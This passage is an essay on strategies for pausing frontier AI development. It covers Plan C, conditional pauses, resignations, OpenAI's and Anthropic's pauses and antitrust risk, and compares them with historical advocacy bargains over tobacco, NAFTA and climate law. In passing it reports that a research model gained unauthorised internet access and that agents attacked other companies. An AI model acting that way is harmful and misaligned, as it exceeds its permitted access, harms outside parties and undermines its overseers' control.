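Irving also says that getting a company to promise a conditional pause is not necessarily easier than getting it to pause. A company that promises to pause if its rivals do must later act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and how they will react, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. Anthropic made a promise of this kind in June 2026, when it offered to pause if its rivals verifiably did.

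Irving's plan partly shares this problem, because the paused company has to decide whether its rivals have paused too. But when nobody can tell, a company that has only promised to pause keeps training, while one that has already paused stays paused, at least until its managers start to worry about losing customers.

Others want a whole country to pause first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group that supplied Alexander's lettered plans, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says he would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

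### Whether Plan C is just racing

Buterin raised a more personal objection on 28 November. He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and he thinks Plan C contradicts what Alexander used to teach. He compares it to a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur and finds the two plans basically the same apart from their tone. As he sees it, the reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should hurry up and build it first.

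Buterin draws mainly on one of Alexander's old essays. *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since a punch hurts just as much whoever throws it. Buterin does not see building superintelligence first as an asymmetric weapon, since a company that is wrong about its own virtue can do it just as well. He also appeals to the rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. If every company that considers itself careful adopted Plan C, all of them would be racing to build superintelligence.

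Alexander answered on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints part of his answer. He favours win-win bargaining, so his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he doesn't think people should then press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army just because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

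Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thinks these are the wrong comparisons. He imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another of his examples, a company that worked on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than the competition.

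Each set of analogies assumes an answer to the disputed question. A Ukrainian victory would be good for Ukraine, so deserting makes defeat more likely and gains nothing. A doomsday device kills everyone, however upstanding its builders are. The right comparison depends on how likely a careful company is to build superintelligence safely with only a few months' lead, which is mostly a question about c. Buterin's objection applies either way, because even if careful companies would do much better than careless ones, the careless ones may sincerely believe they are careful.

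### What followed the resignations

Mowshowitz heads one part of his reply "People Quitting Major Labs While Raising Alarms Obviously Works". Jacob Coxon is a strong example. He worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic from May 2026. According to Huxiu's summary of interviews in New York Magazine, he came to fear the models he expected to train next. Researchers still supplied the ideas and direction, but he was afraid that humans were starting to lose control of the work.

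On 9 September he announced on X that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (The News International, 2026) credits him with prompting a wave of unusually blunt warnings from staff at both companies. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, covers the struggle to turn these warnings into action.

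Researchers had been quitting over safety for years without provoking a reaction like the one to Coxon's post. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that people had become more receptive to such warnings by September, because OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies and its models had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. If Lambert is right, the same post might have gone unnoticed a year earlier, and the next researcher to quit may not get as much attention as Coxon did.

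Two departures from OpenAI in 2024 show how different the results of leaving can be. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on how to align superintelligence, resigned in May and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, which is roughly what Alexander would fear. But Leike joined Anthropic the same month, which is good for Plan C. Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing OpenAI's agreement never to criticise it. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project and co-write *AI 2027*, which OpenAI probably would not have let an employee publish. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

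So resignations can raise awareness, but it is much less clear whether they slow development. Amodei called for slower development in the same week that Coxon's post appeared, but he gave other reasons. The newsletter issue that covered Coxon's resignation also covered OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Coxon's case hardly tests Alexander's main fear, because Coxon's work at Anthropic made models stronger, not safer. A better test would be an entire alignment team resigning from a careful company at once.

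### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice shortly before the autumn argument. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, as Axios reported in an article on the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. The second pause was broader. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

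Neither pause is known to have led a rival to stop, but this is little evidence for Alexander and Decker's position. Rivals learned that OpenAI had a leak to fix, which gave them a reason to check their own systems but no reason to think OpenAI was offering to slow down if others would. Everyone could also expect training to resume once the fault was fixed, and eleven days gave competitors little time to react and governments no time to negotiate.

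The pauses are also weak evidence of how much a company loses by stopping. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a month of announcing the first pause. A company that stops for two weeks can keep its staff and customers, and may soon make up any losses. Still, OpenAI showed that a leading company can halt its most important work, change how it operates and start again, so a temporary pause of the kind Irving wants is at least practical.

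The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a slightly better test, because it didn't follow an accident. But the rest of the company's research continued. Lifland estimates that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's promises. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, then in Lifland's model, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later than otherwise, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the reasoning is sensible. When AI does much of the research, the start date of a training run matters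 less than what the researchers' AI is doing in the meantime.

Rivals had barely had time to respond by early December. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Wanting to pace may be an improvement on July, but it isn't a matching delay.

### The legal risk of pausing together

On 18 September, two days before OpenAI's second pause began, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption to let companies talk about safety. Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

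American antitrust law generally lets a company reduce its own output but forbids competitors from agreeing to reduce theirs. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous.

This is awkward for Alexander, because Plan C depends on careful companies agreeing to pause together, and the lone pause he objects to is legally much safer. Irving's version could fall somewhere between the two. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors that it would end a price war but start again if its rival didn't follow. A company that publicly offered to pause on similar terms would need good legal advice, although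 a court might well treat an attempt to prevent extinction differently from an attempt to raise prices.

Governments could remove the antitrust problem by ordering the pause themselves. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without a government order, guidance might be enough for companies to share test results, but it seems unlikely to make them comfortable agreeing to stop training.

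### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a leading company that stopped all its capability research for several months, without an accident prompting it, and announced in advance what would make it resume. If rivals then cut back their own training, Alexander and Decker would have to take unilateral pauses more seriously. If rivals instead hired the company's researchers and took its customers, Irving would have to explain why the next attempt would go better. But if Alexander is right, the experiment would use up the lead that Plan C needs.

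A shorter pause could still show how much the followers' progress depends on the leader's. Suppose the leader pauses for 60 days. If the followers close the gap by 60 days, they weren't depending on the leader's progress. If they close it by only 20, pausing alone slows the race considerably. Outside evaluators would have to confirm that the leader had really paused, since it might be improving models it hadn't released.

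To find out whether resignations slow the race, someone would need to track those that got little attention as well as the famous ones, and learn who replaced the people who left and what happened to their projects. The companies have most of this information and little reason to publish it.

How likely Plan C is to work would remain an open question. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and he doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence. If he is right, a company's two-month lead has little value, and its employees lose much of their reason to stay. But those two months could matter more than anything else the company does if AI can quickly do most of the alignment research itself.

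## Bargaining with an industry: the 1997 tobacco settlement

Advocates who bargain with AI companies hope to win safeguards, while their critics fear that bargaining only makes a dangerous industry look respectable. American anti-smoking campaigners had much the same argument in 1997, after one of them joined secret talks with the cigarette companies. They all wanted to reduce deaths from smoking, which was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, but they disagreed about whether to shield the companies from lawsuits in return for money, marketing limits and regulation.

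### The lawsuits

For nearly forty years, smokers had sued cigarette companies and almost always lost. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent treating poor patients with smoking-related illnesses. The companies usually told juries that smokers had chosen the risk, but taxpayers had not. By the end of 1997, 41 states had sued. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) give the fullest account of what followed, although Bloch held a post in one of the rival coalitions and Daynard had represented people suing the industry.

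The companies were also under pressure from whistleblowers and leaked documents, which showed that they had long known nicotine was addictive, and from the lawsuits, which were lowering their share prices. In 1996 they began secret talks with several attorneys general. Anti-smoking groups all condemned the talks when the news came out that summer. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine who had made thousands of internal industry documents public, recalls in Multinational Monitor's *What's Good for Tobacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998) that health groups agreed in October not to enter a deal with the industry.

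### Myers joins the talks

Matthew Myers was the top lawyer at the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, which the American Cancer Society and other donors had helped set up in 1996. According to Frontline's *Matthew Myers*, an interview for American public television, the White House insisted that he join any talks so that someone would represent public health. Myers had called tobacco executives the greatest mass murderers in history, but on 3 April 1997 he went to a hotel in Virginia to meet the chief executives of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds.

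Myers expected the talks to collapse that afternoon. Instead, the companies' lawyers went through the attorneys general's agenda item by item and made offers concrete enough that he wanted to find out how much more they would concede. The companies also wanted never to be taken to court again, which he thought outrageous. That night he arranged a call with the heads of several large health organisations, including the Cancer Society and the American Heart Association. By his account, they hoped he would carry on while they decided whether anyone else should go. Most other campaigners learned of the talks when the public did, less than two weeks later.

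Most campaigners thought it was simply wrong for an anti-smoking group to negotiate in secret with the industry. Others replied that they couldn't stop the talks, so someone competent ought to be there. Glantz disagreed, and thought there would have been no deal without Myers. He may have exaggerated, since the first round of talks began without him. But the White House's insistence suggests that politicians thought they needed a respected health advocate in the talks, perhaps partly to help sell the result.

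### The terms of 20 June 1997

The negotiators announced their agreement on 20 June at a Washington hotel, where Moore called it "the most historic public health achievement in history". The preamble, reproduced in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997), promises "a total reformation and restructuring" of how companies make and sell tobacco.

The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, some of it for anti-smoking advertisements. They would take down their billboards and stop using people and cartoons in advertising, including the Marlboro Man and Joe Camel. They would pay fines if teenage smoking did not fall by 30% in five years, 50% in seven and 60% in ten. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate cigarettes but could not ban nicotine for 12 years.

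In return, the state lawsuits and pending class actions, in which many smokers sue together, would end. At a House of Representatives hearing the following February, a member said the industry's "huge payoff" also included immunity from class actions and from punitive damages for past misconduct, and a yearly limit on the damages companies paid. Congress would have to pass all this into law, because the negotiators could not sign away other people's right to sue.

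Weissman pointed out in *The Great Tobacco Bailout* that the small print made the terms less impressive. The companies could deduct the payments from their taxes, cutting the real cost to about $221 billion. The industry would be fined $80 million for each percentage point by which it missed its target, up to $2 billion a year, so after missing by 25 points it would pay nothing extra for more teenage smokers. Companies that had followed the rules in good faith could apply to get three quarters of their fines back. Before the FDA could regulate nicotine, it would have to go through a trial-like procedure and show, among other things, that its rule would not create a black market.

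Investors bid up tobacco shares by 15% as news of the talks leaked. Glantz argued that anything that helps the industry in the long run hurts public health, and by that reasoning the rise alone would have condemned the deal. But the rise isn't enough to show that the deal would hurt public health, because investors dislike uncertainty, and a company that no longer risks bankruptcy in court can be worth more even if it sells fewer cigarettes. The rise does show that investors did not expect the deal to ruin the industry, which some campaigners hoped the lawsuits would do.

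### The case for trading

Myers agreed that the industry was in serious trouble, but he doubted that the courts would destroy it. Most of the attorneys general were willing to settle anyway. Judges were unlikely to order major changes in how the companies did business, and he didn't think bankruptcy was an answer, presumably because someone would buy the brands and keep selling them. A negotiated law could include measures that no lawsuit could win. Supporters added that about 3,000 American children became addicted every day, so waiting for better terms would leave more children addicted.

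In the autumn of 1997 Myers's organisation assembled ENACT (Effective National Action to Control Tobacco), a coalition that included the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the American Medical Association. For months the coalition took no public position on immunity. In early 1998 it said that any terms on liability must not weaken victims' right to seek compensation, but that it would judge each bill as a whole by its effect on public health.

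Opponents wrongly took this to mean that ENACT would accept almost anything. In July 1998 ENACT wrote to House Speaker Newt Gingrich that a proposal from the House leadership would do little to protect children and in some ways would be a step backwards (ENACT 1998).

### The case against immunity

The opponents' coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco, grew to more than 350 organisations. Most were small state and local groups, and the American Lung Association was the only large national health charity. The coalition would have liked a federal law but would not accept any special legal protection for the industry in exchange, citing the medical maxim "first, do no harm".

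The best argument against the deal was that the lawsuits were working and the deal would stop them. The lawsuits had forced the companies to negotiate and had produced documents that embarrassed them and strengthened the case for regulation. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, noted that six months before the deal, a lawyer for many of the states had called it foolish not to settle. In those six months, one company, Liggett, admitted wrongdoing in its own settlement, and a federal judge ruled that the FDA could regulate cigarettes. Humphrey's case was about to expose millions of pages of internal documents, many of which the deal would have let the companies keep secret.

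Events in the states soon strengthened this argument. Mississippi settled alone in July 1997 for $3.3 billion, and its agreement entitled it to any better terms that a later state obtained. When Florida won the removal of tobacco billboards, Mississippi's came down too. Texas and then Minnesota also settled, and Minnesota won the release of the documents and further limits on marketing. None of the four states gave the industry protection from other lawsuits.

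Glantz also thought the national deal was far too cheap. In CorpWatch's *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*, he calculated that scaling up Mississippi's settlement nationally would give $3 trillion. That figure is much too high, because he compared what smoking cost Mississippi's health programme for the poor with what it cost the whole American health system.

Opponents also objected that the deal did nothing about cigarettes sold abroad, where 96% of the world's smokers lived. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader expected other industries to demand the same protection. Local campaigners had watched lobbyists insert loopholes into state laws, and they trusted Congress even less than their state legislatures.

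### Koop and Kessler

Two of the most respected people in American public health, C. Everett Koop and David Kessler, wanted a federal tobacco law without concessions to the industry. Koop had been Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on health, and Kessler had led the FDA when it first claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. At the request of members of Congress, they assembled a committee of health experts and advocates. In July 1997 the committee published a blueprint for tobacco policy and judged that the deal fell far short of it.

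ENACT asked Koop to be its spokesman that autumn. He refused, writing to Glantz that he could not speak for a programme that "aims so low", according to California Healthline's *Public Health*. Myers answered that ENACT had endorsed President Clinton's proposals, as Koop and Kessler had.

The advocates disagreed largely about what Congress would pass. Koop and Kessler thought Congress could act without conceding anything to the industry, and Myers was moving towards that view. In January 1998 he told the Los Angeles Times (*Anti-Smoking Groups Appear to Close Ranks*, 1998) that two months earlier he would have given a different answer about what was achievable, and that aiming too low would be a mistake.

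### Secrecy, silence and personal attacks

By then the dispute was as much about Myers as about the deal. He told Frontline that he had not signed or endorsed the agreement, or negotiated on anyone's behalf. But he had appeared at the press conference and called the deal the "most fundamental change in the history of tobacco control", so people watching could reasonably have thought that the anti-smoking movement had approved it.

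The secrecy made suspicions worse. The draft set aside $500 million a year for anti-smoking campaigns by independent non-profit groups, and critics noticed that Myers's organisation, the Center, qualified. Myers, who had written the passage himself, said he wanted to protect the money from political pressure and promised that the Center would not accept any of it. According to Washington Monthly, the accusation persisted despite his promise. Protesters picketed the Center with fliers showing Myers and its president, Bill Novelli, as "WANTED FOR SELLING OUT THE PUBLIC'S HEALTH".

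Glantz called Myers "a very tragic figure" who was about to undo fifteen years of his own work. When CorpWatch asked what campaigners against other industries should learn from the affair, he answered, "Watch your friends." He also attacked Myers in emails to a large following. The Center often said nothing, and one activist remembered that Glantz spoke up whenever it was silent.

Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a friend of Myers, sets out to vindicate him in *Smoke in Their Eyes*, an insider's history of the settlement. Shatenstein, who is more sympathetic to the other side, complains in a review for the journal *Tobacco Control* that the book hardly considers Myers's decision to attend the first meeting in secret. Shatenstein doesn't doubt Myers's good intentions, but thinks that campaigners who felt betrayed then would not follow him anywhere afterwards.

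Shatenstein's criticism seems fair. Myers consulted the heads of the big charities, but those charities were already the most likely to want a deal, and he left out the people who would have told him not to go.

### The failed truce of February 1998

In January 1998 Senator John McCain, whose committee would write the tobacco bill, asked 34 health groups to agree on a position. Koop and Myers both tried to bring the groups together. At a press conference on 17 February, Koop and Kessler released a letter signed by them and representatives of 20 organisations. Oncology News International's *Health Groups Take United Stand on Tobacco Legislation* reports that the letter asked for full FDA authority and a price rise of at least $1.50 a pack, and opposed immunity for "past, present, or future misdeeds". Newspapers reported that the rift was over, according to the press digest in California Healthline's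 *Settlement*.

Leaders of five ENACT organisations, including Myers, surprised Koop and Kessler with a separate letter, dated the day before. They were willing to support a bill that dealt with the industry's liability "in some limited way".

The joint letter had hidden the disagreement without settling it. It opposed immunity but did not define it, and it rejected "unnecessary concessions", which left room for necessary ones. Save Lives could see a yearly limit on damages as immunity, while ENACT could see it as a tolerable compromise. The groups also had not agreed what to do if the only bill that could pass included such a limit, a choice they faced within three months.

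### The Senate bill

McCain's committee approved its bill by 19 votes to 1, according to Publishers Weekly. The bill would have raised the cigarette tax by $1.10 a pack and penalised companies if youth smoking did not fall. It offered the companies much less legal protection than the June deal, mainly a limit of $6.5 billion a year on what they would have to pay. The companies decided they were getting too little for their money and turned against the bill. They spent $40 million on advertisements that portrayed it as a tax increase, and the health groups could not afford to answer.

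In May, two senators proposed removing the limit on payments. Save Lives and Koop lobbied hard for the change, while Clinton opposed it because he thought it would endanger the bill. The comfortable majority that voted to keep the proposal under consideration included senators who opposed immunity and others who hoped that removing the limit would defeat the bill. The second group's votes are some of the best evidence for Pertschuk's view, since people who wanted the bill to fail thought Save Lives was helping them.

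The amended bill had majority support but not the 60 votes needed to end debate, and Republican leaders withdrew it in June. Koop called this "public health malpractice". Glantz said in *Tobacco Foes See Future In Court* that the bill's failure was not the end of the world, because suing state by state was a better way to proceed.

Pertschuk concludes that the industry weakened the bill but the movement's own leaders struck the "killing blows". Glantz partly agrees. He told Multinational Monitor that distrust over immunity had kept health groups from uniting strongly enough, but he blames the people who pursued a deal. Bloch and colleagues also think the division hurt, but suspect the bill would have failed in that Congress whatever the groups did. A united movement would still have lacked the money to answer the advertisements and would have had to change several Republican votes.

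### What campaigners got without the deal

In November 1998 the remaining 46 states settled with the companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement did not need Congress's approval because it ended only the states' own claims. Philip Morris raised its wholesale price by 45 cents a pack, and its rivals followed, as CancerNetwork's *Activists Worry Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much* reports.

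The states got the money without an enforceable duty to spend it on health. *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004) reports that the leaders of the National Governors Association had promised to spend "a significant portion" on health care, education and helping people to quit. Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014), in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, found that higher payments to states were associated with weaker anti-smoking efforts between 1999 and 2006.

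FDA regulation took much longer. Glantz had not expected the agency to lose in the Supreme Court, but in 2000 the Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never given it power over tobacco. A bill to grant that power passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), but did not become law until President Obama signed it in June 2009.

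Myers's organisation, by then the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, backed the 2009 law, as did the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the Lung Association, which had once led the opposition to his deal. Philip Morris backed it too. Lobbyists for its parent company, Altria, were handing out summaries of the bill before its sponsors introduced it in 2007, according to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*. Rival companies opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising would make it harder to catch up with Marlboro. Glantz remained wary, telling The Nation's Health that compromise with the industry had never served public health in the long run.

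| | The deal of June 1997 | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the public | $368.5 billion over 25 years | About $242 billion, counting the four early state settlements |
| Cigarette prices | Up 60 to 70 cents a pack | Up 45 cents in November 1998 |
| Fines for teenage smoking | Up to $2 billion a year | None |
| FDA authority | At once, with no ban on nicotine for 12 years | From 2009, with a permanent bar on removing all nicotine |
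| Internal documents | Companies could withhold many | Millions public from 1998 |
| Smokers' right to sue | Sharply limited | Kept |

### Lost opportunity or bad bargain

Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, compared the 1997 terms with what campaigners had since won. They found that, apart from FDA regulation, campaigners had achieved many of the deal's policies and several that went further. This is good evidence against any claim made in 1997 that campaigners would get nothing without the deal. The documents alone were a large gain, and they helped the government win a racketeering case against the companies in 2006.

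But the exception matters, because FDA authority was a main attraction of the deal. The law granting that authority came in 2009, twelve years later, and smoking killed about five million Americans in the meantime. Nobody knows how many of them the FDA could have saved. The deal would have given the companies many ways to delay the agency, and even with its powers under the 2009 law, it did not formally propose a limit on nicotine until January 2025.

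Teenage smoking offers a rough test. In the federal government's survey of high-school students, 36.4% were current smokers in 1997, 21.9% in 2003 and 20% in 2007. The rate fell 40% in six years, about the pace the deal demanded, but only 45% in ten years, short of the deal's 60% target. Pertschuk's supporters could say the fines would have kept the decline going. Opponents could answer that companies would have paid the fines and raised prices by a few cents.

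Pertschuk cannot show that a united movement would have won, or that the companies would have honoured a law they had helped write. Nor can Givel and Glantz show that campaigners gained more by refusing the deal than they would have gained from it, since many of the later gains might have come anyway, and some may even have come because of the deal. Myers argues that the June terms became the starting point for Congress, and senators later supported a much tougher bill than anyone had expected a year earlier. Glantz himself said that he would once have thought such a majority "nuts". Bargaining may have made strong terms seem possible, and refusal may have kept the industry from getting what it wanted in return, in which case each camp benefited from what the other did.

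AI safety advocates who negotiate with companies face some of the problems that Myers did. Outsiders may take their presence as approval, and colleagues who learn of the talks from the news will probably suspect the worst. An AI company might also offer to accept regulation in return for protection from lawsuits or stricter state laws, so advocates would do well to agree beforehand on what they would trade. But the tobacco campaigners who refused to bargain had lawsuits as leverage, because millions of people had already fallen ill and could sue. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and lawsuits over lesser harms may not give AI companies as much reason to worry about the worst ones. The difference in time matters even more. Health campaigners lost in 1998 and still won FDA regulation in 2009, though a terrible number of people died in between. Advocates who expect superintelligence within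 a few years may not get a second chance. They may therefore be more tempted to accept a poor agreement now, which would also be more dangerous if it used up their only chance to get a good one.

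## Bargaining with an industry: environmental groups, NAFTA and climate law

The tobacco campaigners who refused a deal could go back to court. American environmentalists have had the same argument about whether to make a deal at least three times, usually with weaker alternatives. Some of them gave up a canyon to save some sand dunes, endorsed a trade agreement in return for environmental promises, and offered polluters free permits in return for a limit on emissions. Each time, other environmentalists thought the concession was too large.

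### The Sierra Club and Diablo Canyon

In the 1960s the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) planned a string of nuclear reactors along the California coast. It had already abandoned one at Bodega Bay, after a fight with local opponents and the discovery of an earthquake fault under the site. So when it bought land at Nipomo Dunes, it decided to talk to conservationists first. William Siri, the president of the Sierra Club and a biophysicist who considered nuclear power safe, wanted the dunes for a state park. He reached a verbal agreement with PG&E's managers that if the club endorsed a reactor at Diablo Canyon, the company would leave the dunes for the state to buy.

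Schrepfer (1992), in *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, describes how little the club knew about what it was giving up. Siri and a local ally told the board in May 1966 that the canyon was a "treeless slot", though Siri had only flown over that part of the coast and his ally had only walked near the canyon's mouth. The board approved the trade 9 to 1. Martin Litton, probably the only director who had seen the canyon, was away. He later showed colleagues photographs of the place, which had record-sized oaks and a shore full of abalone, and called the vote "fraudulently obtained".

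David Brower, the executive director, had made the club famous by fighting dams near the Grand Canyon. He sided with Litton and with Frederick Eissler, the director who had voted no because he feared reactor accidents. When Eissler asked Siri to send members an article about radioactive contamination, Siri refused, saying few of them knew enough science to judge it.

Supporters of the deal increasingly argued about authority instead of the canyon. They said the board had given its word and the staff had no right to campaign against it. This argument persuaded even some people who disliked the deal. George Marshall, the club's next president, privately called it "a sad day" when PG&E leased the canyon, but in the Sierra Club Bulletin (1967) he warned members that using petitions to reverse the board's decisions could "hamstring" the club. That April, members backed the board by 11,341 votes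 to 5,225.

Brower's allies won a majority on the board in 1968 and reversed the policy. This angered many members, who defeated Brower's slate three to one the next year. By then the club was also running a deficit, and his critics accused him of spending its money without permission. He resigned in May 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth.

The club lost its best-known leader in the split, which Siri called a "civil war", and some old friendships ended. The split doesn't seem to have driven members away, since the club reported 54% growth that year. The club's delay in taking a position on nuclear power probably did more harm. Schrepfer argues that it put off the decision until the 1970s because the fight had become one about loyalty. The club did not testify when the state held hearings on the plant, though a new group that Eissler had founded did. In 1973 the public learned of a large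 fault about two and a half miles offshore, but by then PG&E had invested $650 million. The club came out against new reactors in 1974 and against Diablo Canyon in 1979, but the plant still opened in 1985.

Friends of the Earth campaigned against nuclear power from the beginning. It grew to more than 39,000 members under Brower, according to Atomic Insights' *Atomic Show #256*, and now has groups in 76 countries, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Foundation of "Friends of the Earth"*. *The Structure of Social Movements* (Gerlach, 1999) argues that movements mostly divide while they are growing, and that different groups can reach different people. That fits this case, although about 20 million Americans joined the first Earth Day in 1970, so both organisations might have found plenty of recruits without a split.

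Schrepfer thinks historians' usual account of the quarrel, as one about whether to bargain with industry, is mostly wrong. Brower himself wanted the board to go back to PG&E and negotiate something better, and he had once recommended reactors as an alternative to dams. He and Siri disagreed more deeply about nuclear power and economic growth, which makes their dispute an imperfect match for disputes between people with the same aims. The deal worked as a bargain, in that the state eventually acquired the dunes for a park.

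### NAFTA and its side agreement

By 1993 the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth both opposed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Many environmentalists feared that trade panels would strike down American laws. Two years earlier, a panel applying world trade rules had decided against an American ban on tuna from boats that netted dolphins.

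In May 1993 seven large groups offered to support NAFTA if the governments added enough environmental protection. President Clinton's negotiators produced a side agreement in August. Mary Kelly, who reviewed it at the time, notes that five of the seven endorsed it based on the text and some reported verbal promises. The five were the World Wildlife Fund, the National Audubon Society, the National Wildlife Federation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). Conservation International also endorsed it. The Nature Conservancy did not take a side, and Defenders of Wildlife decided the text was too weak and opposed NAFTA.

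The opponents also included Greenpeace, the Humane Society, the consumer group Public Citizen and about 300 local groups. A lawsuit by Public Citizen, the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth briefly threatened to stop NAFTA (Breger 1993, *Trade on Trial*). In June a judge ordered the government to study the environmental effects first, which would have taken years. An appeals court reversed the order in September.

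Kathryn Fuller, president of the World Wildlife Fund, argued that growth would give Mexico the money to protect its wildlife. Other supporters cited economists who had found that pollution tends to fall as living standards rise. The American Humane Association replied that the side agreement's new commission could examine a country's failure to enforce its environmental laws, but could do nothing if the country had no such laws. The commission also could not resolve disputes over laws on managing natural resources.

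The New York Times reporter Keith Schneider thought the feud set national groups in New York and Washington that were willing to compromise against groups that relied on local activists. Animal People's *Animal and habitat protection groups split on North American Free Trade Agreement* (1993) attributes the feud to differences in ideas and allies. Supporters of NAFTA generally liked free-market solutions, while opponents preferred government action and had often worked with trade unions, which feared losing jobs to Mexico. The sociologists Michael Dreiling and Brian Wolf later also traced the division to the groups' ideologies and alliances.

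Hogenboom (1995) found a similar division between moderates and critics in Mexico and Canada, so the split was not just a product of Washington politics. The quality of the deal mattered as well as the groups' ideas and allies. Defenders of Wildlife made the same offer as the others in May, then changed sides after seeing the result.

The White House used the six groups' endorsements to promote NAFTA. Its *NAFTA Notes* (1993) pointed out that the groups had 7.5 million members, although belonging to a group such as the Audubon Society did not mean supporting the agreement. The House passed NAFTA in November by 234 votes to 200. Tiemann (1994), in *Trade and Environment*, calls the side agreements "critical" to its passage. Smith (1993), in *Assessing the NAFTA Side Agreements*, had thought they were doing more harm than good, because they alienated free-market politicians. NAFTA would have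 failed if 17 of its supporters in the House had switched, so the endorsements could easily have decided the vote, as could the favours that Clinton offered to representatives from sugar and citrus districts.

The side agreement delivered less than its supporters expected. It committed each country to enforce its own environmental laws, and one Democratic congressman praised NAFTA because it allowed fines and trade sanctions for violations. Fuller and Carl Pope of the Sierra Club debated the effectiveness of sanctions, among other points, according to The World's *NAFTA 3-Way* (2013). Pope had reason to doubt them, because no government used the procedure against another in the 26 years before a new treaty replaced NAFTA. Citizens could complain to the commission, but the most they could get was a published report of the facts.

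Companies got much more than citizens did. NAFTA let foreign investors claim money from governments, and one American firm won about $16 million from Mexico after a town refused it a permit for a hazardous-waste site. Karpilow, Solomon and Villamar Calderón (2019) titled their chapter on the side agreement "Sidelining the Environment". Two of them worked for the Sierra Club, which had opposed NAFTA from the start, but the contrast between companies' and citizens' rights is real.

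The Endangered Species Act survived, despite the opponents' fears. Latino and environmental groups also won a development bank that has paid for water and sewage projects along the Mexican border.

### The Climate Action Partnership

EDF and NRDC later led a much more ambitious bargain. EDF's president, Fred Krupp, had argued since 1986 that environmentalists should work with businesses as well as sue them. He helped shape the 1990 law on acid rain, which used cap and trade. Under this system, the government limits total pollution, lowers the limit over time and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Companies that can cut pollution cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to the rest. The law worked and cost less than expected.

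In January 2007 a few environmental groups and ten large companies launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to design a similar law for greenhouse gases. It soon had more than 30 members, including BP, Shell, General Electric and Duke Energy, which ran 20 coal-burning power plants. The companies expected regulation and wanted to influence it. "You're either at the table or on the menu," a manager at the chemical company DuPont told Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) for *The Too Polite Revolution*, their account of the campaign.

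All of USCAP's members had to agree on its blueprint, which took two years of meetings. The plan, published in January 2009, would have cut American emissions by up to 80% by 2050, but most of the cuts came late and companies would get many emission permits free at first. The National Wildlife Federation left before publication because it wanted a stronger plan. USCAP had never invited the leading wind and solar companies to join.

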